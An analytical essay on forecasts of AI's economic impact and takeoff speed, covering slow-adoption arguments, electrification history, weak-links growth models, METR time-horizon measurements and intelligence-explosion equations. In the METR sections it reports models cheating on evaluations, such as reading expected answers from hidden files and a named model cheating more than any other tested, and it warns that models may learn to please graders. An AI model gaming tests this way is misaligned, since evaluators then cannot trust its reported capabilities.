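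Reliability is another limit. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that scores 70 per cent may succeed every time on seven kinds of task out of ten, so a company can hand it those seven. Or it may fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten, so somebody has to check everything. None of the benchmarks the team examined distinguished between these two cases.

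Other obstacles lie outside the AI. Much professional knowledge is unwritten, and regulations forbid some uses of AI. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious. A new medical treatment often needs clinical trials that last 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of people.

The usual reply, as Sarma and colleagues describe it, is that a highly capable system could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that hold up its own deployment. This is convincing for some of these obstacles. A TED-AI could connect itself to a company's old software and ask the staff how things are really done. It would also have to be reliable, since by definition it can automate nearly all remote jobs. But it could not approve its own application to a regulator, and a five-year trial would still take five years. AI could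 therefore shorten the delay much more in an advertising agency than in a hospital.

The two sides disagree about how fast AI is spreading now. Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff often cite ChatGPT's 100 million users in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that these were curious early users, and that the next 100 million took about a year. They also point out that nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. But use of these models rose sharply when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. This counts partly against Narayanan and Kapoor, because one product change removed much of the barrier without users having to learn anything.

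### Doubts about superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor think "superintelligence" is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. In an essay that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes at length, they replace "intelligence" with two ideas, capability and power. An AI may be extremely capable while people and organisations keep control of what it can affect. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of exercising that control.

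They also argue that biology seldom limits human performance. A visitor from the ancient world would find us superintelligent because we have more knowledge and better tools, though our brains are no better. AI is one more tool, so better AI also makes people more capable. Narayanan thinks the comparison that matters is between AI working alone and people working with AI, and that people can stay ahead.

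Some tasks also have limits that no intelligence can overcome. Weather is chaotic, so nobody will ever predict it precisely a year ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor think many other tasks have such limits and that people are already close to them. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander replied that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the best possible score. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they meant teams with training, data and software, not unaided brains.

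Their argument about tools is weaker where the person adds nothing to the team. In chess, which they accept as an exception, a grandmaster can hardly improve on a good program's moves. It is unclear whether office work will go the same way, but that wouldn't require superintelligence. An AI that only matched the best lawyers and accountants, at a small fraction of their cost, would be enough to automate much of their work.

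Narayanan and Kapoor are less certain about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it, and that it would not lead to superintelligence because the important bottlenecks are outside the laboratory. They admit in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens. By July 2026 Narayanan was treating it as achievable in the laboratory. He still said it would not suddenly put everyone out of work, but he described the framework as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. This is a large exception, because the AI Futures Project expects recursive self-improvement in 2027.

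### Forty years of electric motors

The best historical evidence for slow adoption comes from American factories. Manufacturers first used electric motors in about 1884. *The dynamo the computer and ChatGPT* cites figures from the economic historian Paul David showing that motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery in 1900. Steam engines supplied around 80 per cent, according to Devine (1983). Electricity had overtaken steam by 1920, and by 1929 it supplied 78 per cent.

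A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through shafts, gears and belts. At first many owners replaced the engine with an electric one and kept the rest, which gained them little. The large gains came when owners put motors wherever machines needed them, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. That meant new buildings, new ways to train and hire workers, and eventually new labour laws. Narayanan estimates that the whole process took 40 years.

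In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) trace the jump in manufacturing productivity after the First World War to these redesigned factories. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing between the 1910s and the 1920s, so the jump can't be explained by a few industries. According to the IMF (2025), the historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam were also slow, coming only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his engine.

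The date this implies for AI depends on where one starts counting. The productivity surge came about 35 years after the first factory motor. If the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 corresponds to that first motor, the AI surge would come in about 2057. But much of the early delay came from building power stations and lines, whereas AI runs on computers and networks that companies already have, as Anthropic (2025) notes. It also reports that 40 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work, twice the share of two years earlier. If AI is already at the stage electricity had reached in 1900, the surge would come in the 2040s.

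The comparison holds best for the redesign. A company that gives each clerk an AI assistant and changes nothing else is like a factory owner who installed electric motors but kept the belts. The comparison fails in one important respect, because an AI that can do a management consultant's job could help with the redesign, the step that took longest, while an electric motor could not. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* argues that a gradual start is in any case poor evidence that AI will keep behaving like past technologies.

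New firms might not need the redesign. Someone who starts an insurance company in 2028 could plan it around AI from the start, just as someone who built a factory in 1920 could plan it around electric motors. If such firms began with 1 per cent of a market and doubled their share every year, they would have half of it in less than six years, whatever the old firms did. The evidence on this from AI's first years in manufacturing is mixed. McElheran and colleagues (2025) note that established firms face higher adjustment costs than newer, more adaptable ones, but larger firms have still led in adopting AI, helped by their scale.

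Narayanan thinks a world where AI owns firms and hires and fires people would be dystopian even if the AI were perfectly well behaved, and he wants governments to prevent it. He and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". Their slow forecast therefore depends partly on governments preventing AI-run companies, and a country that allowed them might change much faster than one that didn't.

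### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti give a reason to expect slow growth even if every firm adopted AI immediately. Most products need several kinds of work, and a surplus of one kind does little to make up for a shortage of another. Economists call such tasks complements. Jones and Tonetti call them weak links, because the scarcest ones limit how much the others can contribute.

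Imagine a firm of ten people that installs solar panels. Each job takes one person a day to design and one person a day to fit, so the firm finishes five jobs a day. If AI does the design instantly, all ten people can fit panels, and the firm finishes ten jobs a day. Automating half of the work has only doubled output, and a better design program would not raise it further. If the designers can't work on roofs, output doesn't rise at all.

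An economy is more flexible than this firm, because people can buy more of whatever AI has made cheap. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily they can substitute it for other things. If AI can instantly do work that makes up a share s of the economy's costs, and the amount of other work stays the same, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). The table applies this formula to several values of s.

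| Work that AI does instantly | Share of the economy | Output at σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | × 1.01 | × 1.02 | × 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | 33% | × 1.2 | × 1.5 | × 3.4 |
| Half of all work | 50% | × 1.3 | × 2 | × 8 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | × 3.6 | × 20 | × 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, and at that value infinitely productive AI in every office job would raise output by less than a fifth. In the last row, people still do 5 per cent of the work, such as sitting up with a confused dementia patient or rewiring an old building, which keeps output below four times today's.

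These numbers are very sensitive to σ. At 0.7, the figure for workers and machines that Erdil and Barnett borrowed from manufacturing, automating half of all work would multiply output by five. The formula also leaves out workers who change jobs. If people initially did all the work, and everyone AI displaced moved successfully into the other half, automation at σ = 0.3 would multiply output by 2.7 instead of 1.3. Retraining that many people would take years, so the lower figure is a better short-run estimate.

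Jones and Tonetti base their forecast on seventy years of American data. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit came from moving more tasks to machines. If that had stopped in 1950, private business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its later growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and equipment don't explain. They counted automated tasks by asking ChatGPT, which is the weak point of the estimate. If the true rate of automation was half of what it reported, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage across private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

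They then simulate two futures. If automation continues as it has in private business, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than it would be at today's growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The model is no longer realistic at that point, but it shows that if AI can eventually remove every weak link, weak links delay an explosion without preventing it.

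Fast forecasters reply that automated research would shorten the list of weak links much sooner. The simulations can't test this because they use a single process to automate both research and ordinary production, so AI research never gets ahead of everything else, unlike in *AI 2027*. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about Jones's work, forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, mainly because its author thinks automation will come earlier. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the dispute to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. AI research also has weak links, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that AI must become cheaper to run as well as more capable before it can overcome them.

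The weak links argument is strong for an economy that AI has only partly automated. Someone who forecasts a fast takeoff can accept every number in the table and still expect explosive growth, as long as AI soon automates the remaining tasks. The argument also gives no reason to expect the dangers to come late. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software to attack the financial system, long before AI had made anyone much richer.

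### What would prove it wrong

So far, the economic record of 2026 fits the slow view. AI writes most of the code at leading laboratories, but it has had no large effect on employment or output across the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at companies that blamed AI for laying off software engineers and found that all of them were under financial pressure. According to *At a glance*, an index of their essays, they published two case studies in August as early evidence that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

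The technical record fits this view less well. Their 2025 judgement that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled, mostly because of AI. In July, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. Two months later, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. He could fairly answer that he had expected AI to do best where results are easy to check. But neither development gives more than a little evidence about how quickly an insurance company or a hospital will change.

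Narayanan and Kapoor's view is hard to refute because they make few dated predictions. They expected 2027 to look much like 2025, and they decline to describe 2035 or 2045.

Jones and Tonetti give a clearer test. They describe their two simulations as extremes, so economic growth well above 6 per cent in 2030 would mean weak links hold the economy back less than they think. Evidence against slow adoption could come earlier, for example if AI-run firms took half of a large regulated market within a few years of entering it. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would not by itself refute the slow view, since Narayanan expects the economy to change slowly even then. If one did arrive, and growth and employment still looked ordinary in 2032, that would be the strongest evidence for the slow view.

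## When AI can do the whole job of an AI researcher

Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 rely heavily on programming tests that a computer can score. AI does very well on these tests, but an AI researcher also has to decide what to investigate and whether a result matters. Forecasters disagree about how soon an AI that excels at these tests will be able to do the rest of the job.

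### How METR measures time horizons

To calculate a model's time horizon, METR first finds out how long people take to do its tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR contracts professionals with an average of about five years' experience, asks them to work as quickly as possible, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then gets six attempts at every task. METR also checks whether models cheat, for example by finding the expected answer in hidden files instead of solving the problem.

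METR then fits a curve to the results. On a task that takes a person t hours, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of h hours has a 1/(1 + (t/h)^k) chance of success, where k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a ten-hour horizon and succeeds on 80 per cent of two-hour tasks, k is about 0.86, and the model should succeed on about 12 per cent of hundred-hour tasks.

The horizon estimates depend on the choice of curve, especially at the 80 per cent level. In March 2026, METR (2026) noted that its curve is very sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks. Other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raise their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent.

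GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, meaning that it had a 50 per cent chance of success on tasks of that length, but its reliability varied widely between tasks. On tasks close to that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a day's work. The people it times are new to each task, and an employee who knew the project would often be faster. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

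### The November 2026 results

By early 2026 the best models were nearly too capable for METR's tests to measure. METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of about 14 hours to 8 or 20 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Longer tasks are expensive to add, because paying one programmer to attempt a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000.

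Cheating also made time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

In November METR published results from a new set of longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people tested. They are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

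The result is close to at least one forecast from the start of the year. In January Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, gave a median of 24 hours for the best horizon at the end of 2026. By March she thought this was much too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Her original median now looks more accurate than her correction, though the comparison is only approximate because METR changed its tasks between her forecast and the November results.

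Outside checks suggest that the growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, a possible bias that remains untested.

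In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian found that going from tasks that take people 3 minutes to tasks that take 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By METR's estimates, models passed through most of the easier range between GPT-4, in 2023, and OpenAI's o1, in late 2024. Part of the growth in time horizons in those years was therefore easy, but that can't explain the fast doublings since.

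### Which horizon and which curve

The AI Futures Project once called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*). To use the test to forecast when an automated coder (AC) will arrive, a forecaster has to choose the horizon an AC needs and the curve that horizons will follow. The table starts from a 50 per cent horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

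| Horizon an AC needs | Date if every doubling takes 3.6 months | Date if each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | September 2027 | August 2027 |
| One working year | October 2028 | April 2028 |
| Ten working years | September 2029 | October 2028 |
| A hundred working years | September 2030 | February 2029 |
| Infinite | Never | November 2029 |

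At today's pace, the choice of curve moves the date for a ten-year horizon by 11 months, compared with three years in *AI 2027*. The pace matters more than the curve. At the seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a horizon of one working year would come in mid-2030 and a horizon of a hundred years in 2034. Requiring 80 per cent reliability would also make every date later.

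Lifland and Jurkovic used the 10 per cent reduction in the original timelines model for *AI 2027*. In 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of that model. He pointed out that "superexponential" only means faster than exponential, so it could describe infinitely many curves. Two such curves, each with three adjustable parameters, could fit METR's data closely even though one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

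Titotal also objected that the model started every simulation from a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's estimate was uncertain, and that it took its doubling time from a recent burst of progress that might not last. He thought the simulations made the forecast look much more rigorous than the evidence justified.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. He accepted some points and promised to change the description of the model, but he disagreed about the method. The AI Futures Project kept the assumption of accelerating horizons in its next model, because steady doubling never reaches an infinite horizon. This is a good argument that growth must speed up at some point if AI is ever to reach one, but it doesn't show that the speed-up has begun or how large it will be.

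The data are also ambiguous. When METR compared curves in March 2025, steady exponential growth fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. But doublings have become faster. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's latest figure is about 110 days. This pattern could reflect either continuing acceleration or a single change to a faster steady pace, for example because companies greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning.

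Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, measured how much this choice affects the AI Futures Model's forecast. One of the model's parameters sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. Changing it could move the AC's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. This range is much wider than the one in the table, partly because the model ties horizons to effective compute instead of calendar time. Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to determine the parameter's value and prefers more direct measures, such as labour uplift, which the AI Futures Project has since adopted.

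### Benchmark tasks and real tasks

Even a correct forecast of METR's time horizons might be a poor guide to work inside a laboratory. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their employees' use of AI. For the same models at 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as those based on Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

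Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation. In METR's own tests in November, the best public models had a time horizon of about 27 hours at 50 per cent success, so their 80 per cent horizon must be shorter. Some real tasks may also be impossible. If a quarter of employees' requests are too vague or can't be done, no model can succeed 80 per cent of the time, however short the tasks are. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less data, is far ahead of the other two companies.

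A constant gap of a factor of 33 would delay the forecasts by only about 18 months, because 33 is about five doublings at METR's latest pace. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, applying a fixed correction to a benchmark trend won't predict when an AC will arrive.

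Redwood Research forecast that, at the end of 2026, AI would have a 50 per cent time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check. Yet it put the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30 per cent, up from about 15 per cent. An AI could therefore reach even the longest horizons in the table on such tasks without being close to replacing researchers.

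### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa's alternative to the AI Futures Model forecasts the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate, f, directly from effective compute, without using time horizons. As effective compute grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve, quickly in the middle and then more slowly as it approaches 100 per cent, which it never reaches.

A few of Kwa's assumptions are enough to approximate the date. In January 2026, AI could automate between 25 and 50 per cent of the tasks. Algorithms were becoming five times as efficient each year and computing power was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. To raise f, the share of tasks AI can automate, from 50 to 73 per cent, effective compute has to grow by a factor of between 4.5 and 67.

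Each further increase by the same factor multiplies the ratio of automated to remaining tasks by 2.7. This ratio is 1 at 50 per cent automation and 99 at 99 per cent, so getting from 50 to 99 per cent takes about 4.6 such increases. With values in the middle of Kwa's ranges, and growth staying at 13-fold a year, AI reaches 99 per cent in late 2031. The date moves to around the end of 2028 with the fastest automation Kwa considers plausible, and to 2034 with the slowest. The full model, which has a median of 2032, also includes slower growth in computing power after 2029, which delays the date, and faster research from automation, which brings it forward.

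Kwa uses Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, to model how much automation speeds up researchers. If AI does a share f of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the work goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. For a project that takes 100 days of labour, automating half of the work leaves 50 days, automating 90 per cent leaves 10, and automating 99 per cent leaves one.

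Research output rises by less than the labour speed-up, so Kwa raises the speed-up to an exponent that represents labour's contribution. The last column of the table uses an exponent of 0.21, the middle of Kwa's range, and holds computing power and the number of researchers fixed.

| Share of tasks automated | Labour speed-up | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | × 2 | × 1.2 |
| 90% | × 10 | × 1.6 |
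| 99% | × 100 | × 2.6 |

The last few tasks to be automated matter most for labour. If a project takes a hundred days of work, going from 90 to 99 per cent automation cuts the remaining work from ten days to one. If AI can't do one of those last tasks, such as choosing the next experiment, the speed-up stays limited however good AI becomes at everything else.

The increase in research output is far smaller than the multiplier of 25 that *AI 2027* gives a superhuman AI researcher, partly because Kwa leaves out superhuman research taste. Research output in Kwa's model still reaches 300 to 3,000 times today's level by 2035, with most of the growth coming from more computing power.

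Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down. The simple model supports this less strongly than it first appears, because it took Kwa only about 15 hours to build and write up, its inputs are educated guesses, and nobody can test it properly against past data, since AI automated very little research before 2025. Also, at 99 per cent automation, people still do the last 1 per cent of the work, whereas a superhuman AI researcher needs no people.

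### AI's research taste

A SAR also needs research taste. Lifland and colleagues estimate that by September 2026 AI's taste was about as good as the median researcher's, but they inferred this from METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. METR has also tested AI's judgement more directly, with less favourable results.

In September, METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on several tasks. These included a budget version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, and a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated. The competition has an objective score, unlike the quality of an argument. In METR's November tests, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful. Designing an evaluation requires deciding what to measure, which is part of a researcher's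 job.

### Judgement that is hard to score

Research taste is hard to train because it can take months to find out whether a decision was right, and the outcome also depends on many other decisions. A laboratory can instead reward something it can measure sooner, such as a benchmark score or a grader's opinion, but a model may learn to score higher without producing anything more useful.

The model by ronbodkin makes this argument more precise with two quantities, transfer and validity. Transfer is the share of an improvement that remains when a laboratory moves from a small experiment to a full-sized AI model. Validity is the share of the improvement in test scores that makes the AI model more useful.

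Suppose a new training method raises a score by 10 per cent in a small experiment. If 80 per cent of that gain survives at full size and half of what survives is useful, the real gain is 4 per cent. Perfect judgement about what survives at full size would raise it only to 5 per cent. More experiments would then help, but the laboratory would still waste half of every improvement until it got better at judging what was useful.

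Bodkin assumes that AI's judgement of validity improves one-sixth as fast as its judgement of transfer, because validity is much harder to check. This assumption delays the forecast arrival of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029.

The delay is only 20 months because the rest of AI research keeps accelerating. The one-sixth figure might be too pessimistic, since METR finds that models are improving even on tasks that are hard to score. It might be too optimistic if much of that improvement comes from models learning what graders like.

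If Patel is right that AI laboratories mostly want to know which training recipe works best, validity matters less. A laboratory that only wants a better coder can check its progress with coding tests. This makes an early SAR more plausible than an early TED-AI, because an AI could become very good at improving coders and AI researchers without learning to judge what makes a good lawyer or manager. But if the tests are a poor guide even to AI research, the SAR would also be late.

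## Whether diminishing returns and limited experiments stop the acceleration

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would not guarantee a fast takeoff, although I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Research usually gets harder as it goes on, and automated researchers would still have to wait for experiments. If either problem is severe enough, automation speeds up research once, and then progress slows again. If neither is, AI could improve its own software faster and faster without any new chips, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion.

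### The growth equation

Economists model the problem with an equation they have long used for research in general. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of AI research that a laboratory gets from a fixed set of chips. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. The equation is:

dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β)

The left side is the speed at which S rises. R is research input, the useful work that goes into improving the software, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a team of constant size would improve S by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the team's annual percentage gain will have halved by the time S has quadrupled.

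When AI does all the research, R grows too, because better software means more automated researchers. R grows less than proportionally to S if those researchers duplicate each other's work. Suppose R grows as S^α. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(α − β), so progress speeds up if α is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Economists usually write this as a ratio, r = α/β, which is above 1 when progress accelerates.

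If β is 0.5, each doubling of S needs 41 per cent more research input than the last. If α is 0.6, twice as many automated researchers supply 52 per cent more input, so each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before. If α is 0.4, they supply only 32 per cent more, and each doubling takes 1.07 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take three years and nine months when α is 0.6 and seven years when it is 0.4. The parameter b in the AI Futures Model describes the same balance for research taste alone, and a b below 1 corresponds to an r above 1.

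### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet measure r for fully automated research, so economists estimate it from human researchers. When the number of researchers grows steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. Tadepalli estimates that each year AI gets about 2.5 times as efficient at a fixed task, while research staff at the leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. Efficiency is growing slightly faster than staff, which gives an r of 1.07.

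Other economists have studied particular fields. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess in 2024, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied several areas of AI research in 2025. Also in 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how fast efficiency and research effort had grown across various fields. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden took their range from computer vision. The table uses figures Tadepalli collected.

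| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Leading AI laboratories | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |

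Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above it. Language models are also the most relevant field, so the table is some evidence that progress would accelerate.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses several weaknesses of the estimates in detail. The most serious is that computing power grew very quickly over the same years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from having more chips. If so, r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing.

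One study that Tadepalli uses retrained old language models with and without particular innovations, and accounted for an almost 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Nearly all of the gain came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. The other changes improved efficiency about 2.6-fold over the whole period. If only those other changes could continue with a fixed supply of chips, r would be about 0.1. This estimate is probably too low, because a laboratory that stopped buying chips would still own many and could look for methods that work at that scale.

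Other errors make estimates of r too low. Most estimates cover only the main training run and leave out later training and better tools. They also treat better AI as equivalent to more AI, though many mediocre researchers might never have the idea that one brilliant researcher has. Ho and Whitfill also measure research input crudely, by counting the people who publish papers in a field, which misses useful work done in neighbouring fields.

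### How large an explosion

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how quickly AI progress would accelerate. Averaged over three areas of AI research, α is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, as doublings do today, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

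That date depends on the sizes of α and β as well as their ratio. An α of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, although economists normally expect researchers to get in each other's way. If α is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speedup takes almost two years. However, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump when automated researchers take over. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could already run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models.

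Davidson and Houlden include both that initial jump and a limit on how efficient software can become. They estimate that a software intelligence explosion would have about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten. Erdil's guess of ten years of progress in six months would therefore be an unusually large explosion by their estimate.

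The limit is the most speculative part of their model. To estimate it, Davidson asked various people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain. He later agreed with a critic that the uncertainty is much wider than the simulations allow, and that the simulations should give more weight to dramatic explosions. The limit has little effect on whether progress starts to accelerate, but it largely determines how long the acceleration lasts.

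### When experiments are scarce

So far the equation has treated labour as the only input to research. Automated researchers also need compute for experiments, and in a software intelligence explosion the supply of chips is fixed. The effect of this limit depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Researchers can sometimes think harder instead of running an experiment, or design a smaller one. But if every idea needs a large test, extra researchers will mostly be waiting for compute.

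If labour L and experiment compute K have equal weights and the elasticity is σ, research output is (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L (the Cobb-Douglas case). The table shows how much output rises if a laboratory adds labour but no compute.

| Elasticity | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
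| 0.5 | × 1.8 | × 2.0 | × 2 |
| 0.7 | × 2.4 | × 4.5 | × 5 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | × 3.2 | × 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | × 4.6 | × 330 | No limit |

The rows give fairly similar results with ten times the labour, so a laboratory whose automated researchers had expanded its workforce tenfold could easily mistake an elasticity of 0.7 for one of 1. With a thousand times the labour, the difference between those elasticities determines whether there is an explosion.

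Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how the elasticity changes the condition on r. If it is above 1, automated researchers can largely do without extra compute, and an r above 1 is still enough. If it is exactly 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case), labour counts only in proportion to its weight, so r must be above 2 if labour and compute have equal weights. None of the central estimates given earlier is that high. If the elasticity is below 1, research output has a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

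An elasticity below 1 would rule out an explosion but still allow a burst of faster progress, possibly a large one, before the shortage of experiments stopped further gains and diminishing returns slowed research down.

### What the laboratories' spending implies

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing power as the relative price of the two changed. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. If wages double relative to the price of compute and a company responds by using six times as much compute per employee, the elasticity is about 2.6, whereas if it uses only 1.4 times as much, the elasticity is 0.5.

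Whitfill and Wu's main estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58, which would make them good substitutes. When they replaced research compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest training runs, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

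The estimates disagree because the price of compute fell while the price of a full-sized experiment rose. If the price of compute halves while the largest training runs grow tenfold, for example, a full-sized experiment costs five times as much. Over the decade, laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute. If they wanted compute itself, they were buying more of it as it got cheaper, so they must have been using it in place of labour. If they wanted full-sized experiments, they were spending a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they had no substitute for it.

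The data can't show which of these is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how compute was split between research and training. It came from a report by The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of full-sized experiments a laboratory could run never changed, so they warn that the lower estimate could be badly wrong. The staff figures also include salespeople and managers, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources.

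The higher estimate also depends heavily on how the price of compute is calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price differently, though they say their results were similar in every variation they tried. An estimate below 1 means that research output would have a ceiling, but with equal weights that ceiling would be more than 300 times today's output, so it would hardly matter in practice.

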